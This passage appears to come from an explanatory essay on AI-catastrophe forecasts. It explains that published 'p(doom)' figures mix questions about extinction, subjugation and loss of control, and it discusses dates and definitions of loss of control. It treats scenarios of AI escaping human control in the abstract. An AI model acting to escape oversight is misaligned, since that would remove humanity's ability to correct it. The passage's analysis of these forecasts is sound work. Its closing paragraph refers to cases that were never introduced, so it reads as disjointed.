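Forecasts of AI catastrophe suffer from this problem. People often quote a "p(doom)", an informal estimate of the probability that advanced AI will end badly. Globaia finds that published figures answer at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly.

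*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference version of Amadori and colleagues' paper, reproduces a list of these estimates and describes them as chances of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. Paul Christiano's figure is 50 per cent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives 10 to 25 per cent, but his figure includes intentional misuse. It could therefore cover a case in which a dictator uses obedient AI systems to destroy his enemies, even though no one has lost control of the AI.

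Missing dates cause similar trouble. Globaia converts forecasts into yearly risks to make them easier to compare. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which is about 1 in 2,500 a year over 75 years. A survey of AI researchers produced a figure of 10 per cent but set no date, so Globaia can't convert it.

A written definition doesn't always prevent confusion either. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control includes the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) suggests that this probably refers to a range of losses that people could still reverse. Taken literally, though, the phrase could also cover extinction, since nobody would be left to regain control. Forecasters might therefore differ on whether to include extinction in their estimates for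 loss of control.

Forecasters can give probabilities without first deciding how to classify every borderline case. The forecaster who put 20 per cent on borderline cases could report that figure separately and list the cases it covers. A reader who counts the steward as AI control, or a treaty as shared control, could then reassign those cases and recalculate the totals.
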